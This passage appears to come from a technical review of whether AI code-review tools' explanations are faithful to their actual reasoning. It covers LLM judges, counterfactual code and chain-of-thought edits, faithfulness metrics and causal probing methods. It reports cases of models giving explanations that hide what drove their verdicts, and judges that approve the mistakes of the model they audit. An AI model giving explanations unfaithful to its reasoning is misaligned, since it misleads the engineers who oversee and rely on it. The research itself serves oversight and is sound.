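Judges also respond to details unrelated to what the program does. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) altered only the judge's prompt and found that distracting text reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy on software tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) describes similar effects from unusual variable names and from comments that present the programmer as an expert. A judge that shares such weaknesses with the model it audits will tend to approve that model's mistakes, as happened with the outdated cache comment.

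Narrower questions may help. Liu and Gao gave models false assurances that a missing safety check was present. Checking each assurance against the code in a separate step, and showing the model which ones had failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points. A second model gained half as much, which was not statistically significant.

In the more cautious design described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), an LLM reconstructs the context that a static analyser needs, and the analyser determines whether to keep a warning. Methods that let the LLM decide often removed more false alarms, but they also dismissed confirmed bugs with every model tested.

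### True of the program, true of the model

None of these audits examines how the model reached its verdict. In the cache example, VERA correctly rejects the explanation as false. But if the model relied on the outdated comment, the explanation also faithfully describes the model's mistaken reasoning, and an engineer assessing the tool could learn from it.

If the model had correctly blamed the read in audit_log, VERA would have accepted that explanation, even if the model had flagged the function because it resembled vulnerable code seen in training and had worked out the details afterwards. This worry is realistic because, in the manual audit, the four models called both the vulnerable and the patched version vulnerable in 33% to 58% of pairs. As with the brake controller, a verdict that stays the same after the repair probably did not depend on the defect. Tests that change the input apply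 this idea systematically.

Structured explanations have the same limitation. When a model cites "Step 3" in a DAGVUL graph, the citation doesn't show that it used that step to reach its conclusion. Rewarding correct root causes should make explanations true more often, but could also teach a model to describe the right cause after recognising the code in some other way.

Some definitions of faithfulness mix it with soundness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines faithfulness as a correct causal account of the model's computation, but also lists sound reasoning among its requirements. By that definition, an accurate report of bad reasoning would not be fully faithful. Separating faithfulness from soundness is more useful for auditing a tool, because an engineer needs to know when the tool's reasoning is bad.

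Broader benchmarks suggest that faithfulness and correctness often don't coincide. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), 185 of 790 correct answers, or 23%, came with unfaithful reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) inserted wrong reasoning into models' chains of thought, and models that followed it faithfully tended to give wrong answers. After controlling for differences between models and tasks, it found no significant relationship between faithfulness and accuracy. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found no consistent association. All three compare faithfulness with the correctness of the answer, so they don't show how often an explanation that is true of the code is unfaithful to the model.

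## Testing explanations by changing the input or the stated reasoning

An engineer can test whether an explanation is true of the model without access to its activations. Changing a factor that the explanation gives as the reason for a verdict should usually change the verdict, while changing a factor it leaves out should make little difference. When the model writes a chain of thought before its verdict, the engineer can also alter that text and check whether the verdict changes to match.

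### Changing the code under review

The brake-controller tool's explanation names the missing length check and leaves out the comment "TODO: unsafe". To test the factor that the explanation names, the engineer adds one line before the call to memcpy:

```c
if (len > sizeof frame) return;
```

The engineer tests the omitted factor by deleting the comment from the original function. If the explanation is faithful, the report should disappear after the first edit and stay after the second.

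Both edits change more than the factor of interest. Besides fixing the defect, the new line adds an if statement and an early return, which a model might take as a sign of careful code. Adding "if (msg == NULL) return;" instead gives the function a similar guard but leaves the defect in place. If the report disappears in both cases, the model is probably reacting to how the code looks. Replacing the comment with "TODO: rename" tests whether the word "unsafe" matters or only the presence of a comment.

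Outputs vary between runs, so the engineer needs to run the tool many times on each version. Suppose the tool reports the defect in 48 of 50 runs on the original function, 45 of 50 after the engineer adds the length check, and 10 of 50 after the engineer deletes the comment. These results would be strong evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, because the verdict depends much more on the comment, which the explanation never mentions, than on the missing check.

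A report may also survive the added check because the model looks for a length check but fails to recognise this one. Its explanation would then be false about the new code but faithful, because the model did rely on a mistaken reading that the check was missing. Writing the check in several ways helps, since the model may recognise some of them. But telling whether the model misread the check or ignored it may require intervening on the activations.

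### Comparing stated influences with real ones

Matton and colleagues turn this kind of test into a score. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job 100 times. It preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and traits but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

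To apply the test to a whole dataset, the researchers use GPT-4o as an assistant. It lists the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes new versions in which one concept has a different value or is missing. The model under test then answers every version 50 times. For a question x and a concept C, the causal effect is

CE(x, C) = the average, over all changed versions x′, of D_KL( P(Y | x′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

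Here P(Y | x) is the distribution of the model's answers to x. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations, across the original and changed versions, that present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across the concepts in a question. A value of 1 means mentions rise exactly in line with actual influence. A negative value means the model tends to mention less influential concepts more often.

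If the explanations always discuss the length check and renaming the function changes nothing, the invented runs on the brake controller give the following values.

| Concept | Causal effect | Explanation-implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| Length check | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Warning comment | 2.08 | 0.00 |
| Function name | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The correlation is about −0.5, but a correlation over three points is unreliable, and 50 runs leave the probabilities uncertain. Matton and colleagues address both problems with Bayesian hierarchical models, which estimate all the questions in a dataset together. Their model of causal effects assumes that concepts of the same category have effects of similar size throughout the dataset, though possibly in different directions. A question's estimate can still differ from the shared value if its own data support the difference. For a review tool, this would mean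 assuming that warning comments matter about as much in one function as in another. That is reasonable on average, but it could lead to underestimating a comment's effect in the rare function where it determines the outcome.

The researchers tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The ranges are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
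|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to establish that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the most faithful. Individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less.

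Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. Both GPT models nearly always declined to choose, saying the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the details about the men's wealth, both models frequently chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered the models' safety training, which their explanations did not mention.

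The method uses GPT-4o to edit questions, but GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes, and an edited program can fail in more ways than an edited sentence. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, as warning comments and real defects often are. Matton and colleagues suggest handling correlated concepts by changing several at once, but leave this to future work.

### Changing the chain of thought

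Suppose the brake-controller tool writes this reasoning before its verdict: "The buffer holds eight bytes. Nothing limits len to eight. So memcpy can write past the end." The engineer changes the middle sentence to "The caller limits len to eight", deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the verdict depends on the chain of thought, the model should now call the function safe. If it still reports an out-of-bounds write, the verdict probably came from somewhere else, such as the comment.

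The engineer has to choose an edit that the model cannot check against the code. The new sentence meets this requirement because the function does not show its caller. If the engineer had written that the buffer holds 64 bytes, a careful model would check the declaration and reject the claim. Keeping the verdict would then be justified and not a sign of unfaithfulness.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) use tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate steps, so every edit to those steps implies exactly one new answer. In the code task, one of four, a model traces the variables of a short Python function step by step and then predicts its output. The researchers change a value in the trace, work out the output the edited trace implies, and ask the model to answer again.

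Averaged over 12 open models, the answer agreed with the model's own trace in 46% of cases, but it agreed both before and after the edit in only 23%. The two figures were 74% and 16% for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, and 60% and 43% for Llama 3.1 70B. The average drop was between 18 and 24 percentage points on three of the four tasks and 7 points on the fourth, checking statements against tables.

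Somov and colleagues suggest that the stronger code models bypass the trace and compute the output directly from the function, which protects accuracy when the trace is false. The drop shows that the trace does not control the answer, but a model that overrides a false trace may still have used the true one.

Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. A developer who fixes a mistake in a tool's reasoning therefore cannot count on the verdict to change accordingly. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because corrections were possible only on problems where the model's steps had been wrong, and those were probably harder.

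Telling the models to trust the edited steps had little effect. On the code task, Qwen3 8B stayed at 30% under every version of the instructions. Training it to follow edits raised this to 37%, and the same training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 22% to 34%.

The drop nearly vanished when the model passed its steps to an external program that calculated the answer. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original drop came from difficulty with the calculation. But with the external program, a model only has to copy the edited steps for the answer to depend on them, so the result reveals little about how the model reaches a verdict unaided. The setup is still useful for building tools. For example, a reviewer could have a model extract the buffer's size and the largest possible message, and let ordinary code compare them.

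A chain of thought can also leave out information that the model used. *Testing Explainability of Chain of Thought for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three open models repeated their original answers in just 56% to 67% of cases when given only the background passages that their reasoning had cited.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reports more dramatic results from a weaker test. Khanzadeh reversed the first step in the reasoning of an agent built on GPT-4o, let the agent continue from there to a new answer, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge how similar that answer was to the original. Khanzadeh counted a nearly unchanged answer as a violation of faithfulness. The violation rate was 96% for science questions, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for mathematics.

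Because the agent writes new steps after the false statement, it can correct that statement, and Khanzadeh says it often did. If the agent corrects it, the unchanged answer follows from the chain of thought, and counting it as a violation is a mistake.

The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It describes 500 questions, but its discussion covers 30 reasoning traces with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. The three separate rates cannot come from 30 traces, because percentages that round to 96, 92 and 20 need at least 23, 12 and 5 traces, or 40 in total. The paper also gives no similarity threshold for "nearly unchanged". The paper illustrates a method, but it is poor evidence of how often agents' reasoning is unfaithful.

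### Methods made for code

Researchers were studying what influences code models before those models could explain themselves. *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) introduced do_code, which applies causal inference, a set of statistical methods for separating causes from associations. A researcher first draws a diagram of the assumed causes and works out which variables to adjust for. The next steps are to estimate the average effect of a change and try to refute that estimate, for instance by replacing the change with a random one, which should bring the effect close to zero.

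Palacio and colleagues applied do_code in seven scenarios to small models, including versions of GPT-2. Two scenarios resemble the edits to the brake controller. In the first, they compared buggy and repaired Java methods. For two models, prediction errors on the buggy methods differed strongly from those on the repaired ones, with distances of 0.73 and 0.67 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. After they adjusted for other properties of the code, the estimated effects of the bugs were only −0.0003 and −0.0002. They conclude that those properties explained the association.

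The estimated effects of deleting comments were also close to zero, but they failed the refutation tests. For one model, adding a random variable that should have made no difference cut the estimate from 0.0023 to 0.0011. Adjusting for method length could also remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure, because deleting comments shortens the method.

These scenarios measured how well a model predicted the next token, not whether it judged code safe, so the near-zero effects do not mean that a modern review tool ignores bugs. do_code is still relevant to such tools because it shows that a strong association between a code feature and a model's behaviour can disappear after adjustment.

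Vitale and colleagues built FeatureSHAP, a method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. It divides the input into meaningful parts, such as the statements of a function or the requirements in a prompt. It then deletes different combinations of parts and measures how similar each new output is to the original. FeatureSHAP scores each part by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This value is the average change in similarity from including the part, across the possible combinations of the other parts.

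An input with n parts has 2ⁿ combinations, so eight parts require up to 256 runs and 12 parts up to 4,096. Random sampling can reduce the number of runs, but Vitale and colleagues dropped inputs with more than 12 parts from their tests, which excluded about 13% of the code-generation prompts and 6% of the functions for summarisation. Many real source files would far exceed this limit.

To test the scores, the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt and kept only the cases where the output stayed identical. FeatureSHAP gave the sentence between 1.0% and 4.9% of the total score on average, compared with 16% to 19% for random scores. In a harder version, the inserted text came from another prompt in the same dataset. FeatureSHAP then gave it 0.9% to 3.5%, while GPT-5 mini, which estimated the scores from the text, gave it 1.4% to 3.1%. FeatureSHAP more often gave a score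 of exactly zero, but its advantage over GPT-5 mini's estimates was small.

The test is also easy for a method that deletes text and compares outputs. The researchers had already discarded every case in which the inserted text changed the output, so such a method should nearly always give the inserted text a low score. The test does not check whether the high scores belong to the right parts.

Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people, mostly students, who gave the explanations a median rating of 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. The faithfulness question asked whether the most strongly highlighted parts had the most influence on the output. Participants could not see what had influenced the model, so their answers measure plausibility.

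FeatureSHAP scores parts of the input by deleting them, so for the brake controller it could score the comment but not the missing length check. Many vulnerabilities are omissions of this kind, so an engineer would also need edits that add code.

### Whether the measures can be trusted

To judge a measure of faithfulness, researchers need explanations they already know are faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create them by changing the facts a model relies on. They might tell one copy of a model that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. For the first copy, an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful and one that calls her a lawyer is not.

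Causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which a metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Metric | What should happen if the explanation is faithful | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cutting the chain of thought short changes the answer | 28.6–75.2% |
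| Filler tokens | Replacing the chain of thought with dots changes the answer | 26.6–82.4% |
| Adding mistakes | Inserting an error changes the answer | 40.5–59.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the chain of thought leaves the answer alone | 50.9–60.9% |
| CC-SHAP | The same input words drive the answer and the explanation | 31.8–93.9% |
| Simulatability | The explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.5–7.7% |
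| Counterfactual edits | The explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0% |

No metric was reliably better than chance. Paraphrasing came closest, but it was significantly better than 50% in only five of its eight tests.

The scores near zero are misleading because simulatability and counterfactual edits give coarse scores, so the two explanations in a pair usually tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. A coin flip never ties, so 50% is not a fair baseline for these metrics. A yes-or-no version of the filler-token metric ranked 0.8% of Qwen's fact-checking pairs correctly in Zaman and Srivastava's tests, compared with 82.4% for the version in the table, which measures changes in the answer's probability.

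The disagreement between models is more worrying. On the same fact-checking task, the filler-token metric fell to 28.0% with Gemma. A weakness in the benchmark may add to such differences. On the analogy task, the models gave the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the unfaithful one more than half the time, so the changes to the facts had probably not worked. But they did work well for fact-checking, where the reversal occurred.

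Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more hopeful conclusion with a different measure. A predictor model sees a question, the tested model's answer, and a similar question that differs in one or two details. It guesses the tested model's answer to the similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

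NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% in tests of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

Some explanations were misleading. For the ten models that Mayne and colleagues list, in 6% to 15% of cases all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve.

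The two papers are compatible because they test different things. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether a metric can pick the faithful explanation from two that support the same answer, while Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations carry useful information on average. They also use "simulatability" differently. In Zaman and Srivastava's version, the predictor guesses the answer to the original question, and both explanations in a pair point to the same answer. In Mayne and colleagues' version, the predictor guesses the answer to a changed question, where a false reason can lead to a wrong guess. Zaman and Srivastava's low score for simulatability therefore does not apply to the newer measure, but neither paper shows that the newer measure would pass Zaman and Srivastava's benchmark.

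An explanation can also be useful for prediction without being faithful. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The drop was consistent across all five families, which suggests that models have some special knowledge of their own behaviour. But explanations from models with no access to the process they were explaining still provided around nine-tenths of the gain. Much of the benefit probably comes from sensible reasons that many models share.

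A review tool that relies on warning comments could score well for the same reason. If programmers usually leave such comments beside unchecked copies, the explanation "the length is unchecked" will predict most of the tool's verdicts on ordinary code. It will fail on functions with a defect but no comment, or a comment but no defect, and those may be too rare to affect the average. Mayne and colleagues caution that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. An engineer testing the brake-controller tool should therefore include both kinds of function.

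## How causal probing works and how reliable it is

Editing the brake controller's code can show that a verdict depends on the length check, but every edit also changes how the code looks. Causal probing avoids this by leaving the prompt unchanged and altering how the model's activations encode one property, such as whether the code checks the length. The result is informative only if the alteration changes that property fully and little else. Researchers have measured how well alterations meet these two conditions mainly on English grammar, where the right answer is easy to establish.

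### The procedure

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door." The model must fill the gap with "opens" or "open", and the right choice depends on whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural.

1. The researcher chooses a property and lists its possible values. Here the property is the number of the subject, and the values are singular and plural.
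2. The researcher runs the model on many labelled sentences, saves the activations from one layer and trains a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the property from an activation.
3. For a new sentence, the researcher uses the probe to work out how to change the activation so that it encodes "plural" instead of "singular".
4. The remaining layers process the altered activation as usual.
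5. The researcher compares the new output with the original one.

The researcher compares P(y | x) with P(y | x, do(Z = plural)), where x is the sentence, y is the verb and Z is the property. Here "do" means the researcher set the value instead of observing it. If "open" becomes more likely than "opens", the choice of verb depends on whatever the researcher changed.

For the brake controller, the labelled examples would be functions with and without a length check, and the researcher would change the encoding from "unchecked" to "checked".

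Causal probing can only test properties that somebody thought of. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, warn that a researcher may miss the property that matters most to the model's behaviour. For example, a researcher who probed only for the length check would not discover that the tool relies on comments. Davies and Khakzar add that if changing either of two properties has the same effect, the experiment cannot show which one explains the model's behaviour.

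### Why an accurate probe is not enough

After the second step, a probe may be able to predict from the activations whether a function checks the length, but this doesn't show that the model represents or uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives three reasons for doubt. The probe may have learned the task by itself, it may be detecting a correlated property, or the model may never use the information.

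In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, so its high score was weak evidence about ELMo. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores "selectivity", a word that Canby and colleagues use differently.

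Correlated properties are harder to exclude. Suppose most functions with unchecked lengths in the training data also contain a warning comment. A probe for the missing check may then rely partly on the comment. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Training favours a wide margin between the two classes, and using the correlated feature can widen the margin for the hardest examples.

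A probe may accurately detect a property that the model doesn't use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found that a probe was 85% accurate at detecting from BERT's activations whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet when they removed this information from the final layer, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%.

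A more recent experiment gives a mathematical reason for such failures. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained linear probes to read people's birth years from the activations that Llama-2-7B computes for their names. For each direction in the activations, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the direction's covariance with the birth year, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. Suppose one direction has a variance of 10 and a covariance of 1, while another has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arose by chance. The ordinary probe gives the useful direction a weight of 0.1 and the useless one a weight of 10. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become about 0.1 and 0.01.

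Emneby and colleagues then copied the component along the probe's direction from one person's activation into another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. With the ordinary probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the best penalised probe it fell to 7.1, although that probe fitted the birth years less closely. Testing the ordinary probe on new names would have revealed the problem, because its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a toy model, an ordinary probe predicted new data about ten times better than the penalised one and still had almost no effect on the output.

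In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, into thousands of simpler features. Removing features that mattered to both a truth probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of its true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers had picked the shared features partly for their estimated influence on the answer. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%.

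A poor probe score doesn't prove that information is unimportant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. Object activations in the middle layers influenced the models' answers even though probes read the count from them poorly. A probe's accuracy also doesn't identify what to change in a model. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two methods of finding directions in Llama-3.1-8B classified the model's medical errors about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%, but the directions differed considerably.

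### Removing a property or changing its value

Some interventions erase a property from the activation, and others set it to a different value. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) erases it. INLP trains a linear probe, deletes the direction that the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe does much better than guessing. If w is a direction of length 1 and h is the activation, each deletion computes

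h′ = h − (w · h)w

For example, if the activation is (3, 2) and the probe uses only the first number, INLP changes it to (0, 2). RLACE also erases linear information, but it searches for all the directions at once. One part of the algorithm chooses directions to delete, while an opposing part trains the best linear probe it can on what remains.

AlterRep uses the probes that INLP trained, but moves the activation to the other side of each probe's boundary. In the example, it could turn (3, 2) into (−3, 2). A setting called α controls how far past the boundary the activation lands, so α = 0.1 would give (−0.3, 2).

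Gradient-based methods can use nonlinear probes. They calculate which small changes to the activation would make the probe predict the new value, and limit how much any single number in the activation can change. FGSM takes one step in the best direction, while PGD takes many smaller ones. AutoAttack combines several such procedures. Researchers developed all three to find tiny changes to an input that make a classifier fail, so the altered activation may change the probe's prediction without encoding the new value in a form that the model uses.

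Erasing a property can do a lot of unrelated damage. Elazar and colleagues controlled for this by deleting as many randomly chosen directions as they had deleted to erase the property. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94% before any deletion.

| Property erased | Directions deleted | Accuracy after erasing the property | Accuracy after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
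| Grammatical role | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94% | 94% |

The drop from 94% to 7% is weaker evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles than it appears, because deleting 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations was almost as harmful. The result for broad parts of speech is more convincing, because random deletion did little damage in that case.

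Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased information back as an extra input and retrained the final step. For broad parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97%, slightly above the original because retraining itself raises accuracy. For grammatical roles, it recovered only to 74%, so the erasure must have destroyed other information too.

Kumar and colleagues argue that such experiments have a deeper flaw. If the probe partly relies on a correlated property, INLP removes part of that property too, and the model may fail for that reason. They applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the property being erased. The classifiers either became less accurate or began to depend on that property. An experimenter who saw only the drop in accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the classifier had used the property before the erasure.

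Canby and colleagues reply that this evidence covers only linear methods that erase a property, and that methods that set a new value might do better. To test this, they needed a way to score both kinds of method.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the encoding of the property it targets, and selectivity is how little it disturbs other properties. Canby and colleagues measure both with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the intervention, using different data. They also balance the data for the validation probes so that the targeted and untargeted properties are independent, which makes a validation probe less likely to use one to predict the other.

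The formulas compare probability distributions by their total variation distance, written δ. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For an intervention that sets a new value,

completeness = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal)

P_after is the validation probe's prediction after the intervention, and P_goal gives the new value a probability of 1. For an intervention that erases the property, the goal is an equal probability for each of the k possible values, and the formula becomes

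completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P_after, P_goal)

The extra factor stretches the scale so that the worst possible score is still 0. Selectivity compares the validation probe's predictions for an untargeted property before and after the intervention:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

Here m is the largest distance that the prediction could have moved. It equals either the largest probability in P_before or 1 minus the smallest, whichever is greater. If there are several untargeted properties, the researcher averages their scores. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

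reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose a researcher changes "unchecked" to "checked" in the brake-controller model, and the validation probe then gives "checked" a probability of 0.9. The distance from the goal is 0.1, so completeness is 0.9. The untargeted property is whether the function contains a warning comment, and the probe's prediction for it moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4). It moves 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Reliability is 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / 1.65, or about 0.82.

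Because reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, an intervention can't get a high reliability score by doing well on only one of them. An intervention that changes nothing has a selectivity of 1, but if its completeness is 0, its reliability is also 0. An ordinary average would give it 0.5.

These scores depend on the validation probes, which can mislead like any other probes. A completeness of 0.9 means the probe's prediction has changed, but the later layers may still respond to something the probe does not detect. Selectivity covers only the untargeted properties the researcher chose to measure.

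### The results on BERT

In 2024, Canby and colleagues applied these measures to BERT, a 2018 model, which had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb in Wikipedia sentences. The targeted property was the subject's grammatical number. The only untargeted property was the number of another noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in the sentence about the boy. These are the final-layer scores, with each method at its most reliable setting.

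| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a new value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erases the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

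No method was reliable in every layer, so a method that works well at one layer may be a poor choice at another. The gradient-based methods scored highest in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep scored highest in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode grammatical number in a more linear form near the output.

The more reliable interventions also tended to have a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. BERT chose the correct verb 98.62% of the time before intervention, but at most settings AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time. This is fairly good evidence that the direction matters to the output, because AlterRep derives the direction from labels for the subject, without using BERT's verb choices.

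The low scores for INLP and RLACE are harder to interpret. AlterRep scored 0.83 and INLP 0.46 with the same probes, so the difference must come from how each method uses them or from how the measure treats the result. Canby and colleagues point out that every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number. An erased activation therefore resembles nothing that the validation probe saw in training, and the probe may not give singular and plural equal probabilities. In the test set, 69.8% of subjects were singular. If the probe gave "singular" that probability whenever it had no information, even a perfect erasure would get a completeness of only 0.60. The results are a good reason to prefer setting a new value, but they probably exaggerate how badly the erasing methods fail.

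### HDMI

In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method called Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI). It intervenes without a probe, relying on the model's own output instead. They argue that a probe's boundary between singular and plural may not match the one the model uses.

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Suppose the prompt is "The key" and the model is about to write "is". To make the subject plural, HDMI takes the difference between two logits,

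margin = logit("are") − logit("is")

and repeatedly nudges the activation in the direction that increases this margin fastest. Lowering the score of "is" matters as well as raising that of "are". When Khorasani and colleagues dropped the second term from the margin, completeness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.94 to 0.74, while selectivity stayed at 0.81.

The tests of HDMI used the same Wikipedia sentences and the same measures as Canby and colleagues. The table gives each method's reliability in the final layer and adds the earlier figures for BERT.

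| Method | BERT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | not tested | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

HDMI clearly leads on both newer models. (An appendix gives PGD's reliability on Pythia-70M as 0.47 instead of 0.61, but that row appears to be a copy of the Llama results.)

Khorasani and colleagues also used CausalGym, a benchmark in which each group of sentences tests one point of grammar. HDMI scored highest or tied for highest on most groups. On one group, where a question word stands in for a missing subject, it reached full completeness on Llama but a selectivity of only 0.47. Its reliability there was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM.

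Many of the CausalGym selectivity scores are probably uninformative. The untargeted property was the kind of preposition near the end of the prompt. Prompts in the gender group, such as "John walked because", contain no preposition, so the probe has no preposition to misclassify. Every method scored a perfect 1.00 in this group on both models, including FGSM, whose selectivity on Llama was 0.33 with the Wikipedia sentences.

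### Whether HDMI shows what the model normally uses

HDMI finds its intervention by pushing the model's output towards a chosen token. A change in the output therefore shows that the method worked, but it may reveal nothing about how the model normally chooses the verb.

The mathematics makes this objection stronger. Khorasani and colleagues intervened at the final layer, where they treat each logit as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. If w_are and w_is are the weights for the two tokens, the best direction is always w_are − w_is, whatever the sentence. With their settings of 30 steps of size 1, HDMI therefore computes

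h′ = h + 30(w_are − w_is)

This raises the margin by exactly 30 times the squared length of w_are − w_is. The calculation doesn't use the subject of the sentence. The same formula would raise "pear" relative to "apple" even in a model that represents no property distinguishing the two.

As controls, Khorasani and colleagues divided the data into separate parts for designing the interventions, training the validation probes and reporting the results. They also made the targeted and untargeted properties roughly independent in the validation probes' data. HDMI never uses those probes, yet on the Wikipedia sentences they gave the new number an average probability of 0.94 for Llama. This rules out the possibility that HDMI succeeded by exploiting one probe's quirks, which is a risk with FGSM and PGD. The selectivity score of 0.81 also shows that the intervention did not simply scramble the activation.

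The controls don't establish whether the model normally relies on the subject's number. The final layer's activation mainly determines the next token, so a probe trained there to detect the subject's number may instead detect which verb the model is about to produce. The two nearly always agree in ordinary sentences, so training on those sentences gives the probe little basis for distinguishing them. Pushing the activation towards "are" would then make the probe predict "plural" even if HDMI had not changed any information about the subject.

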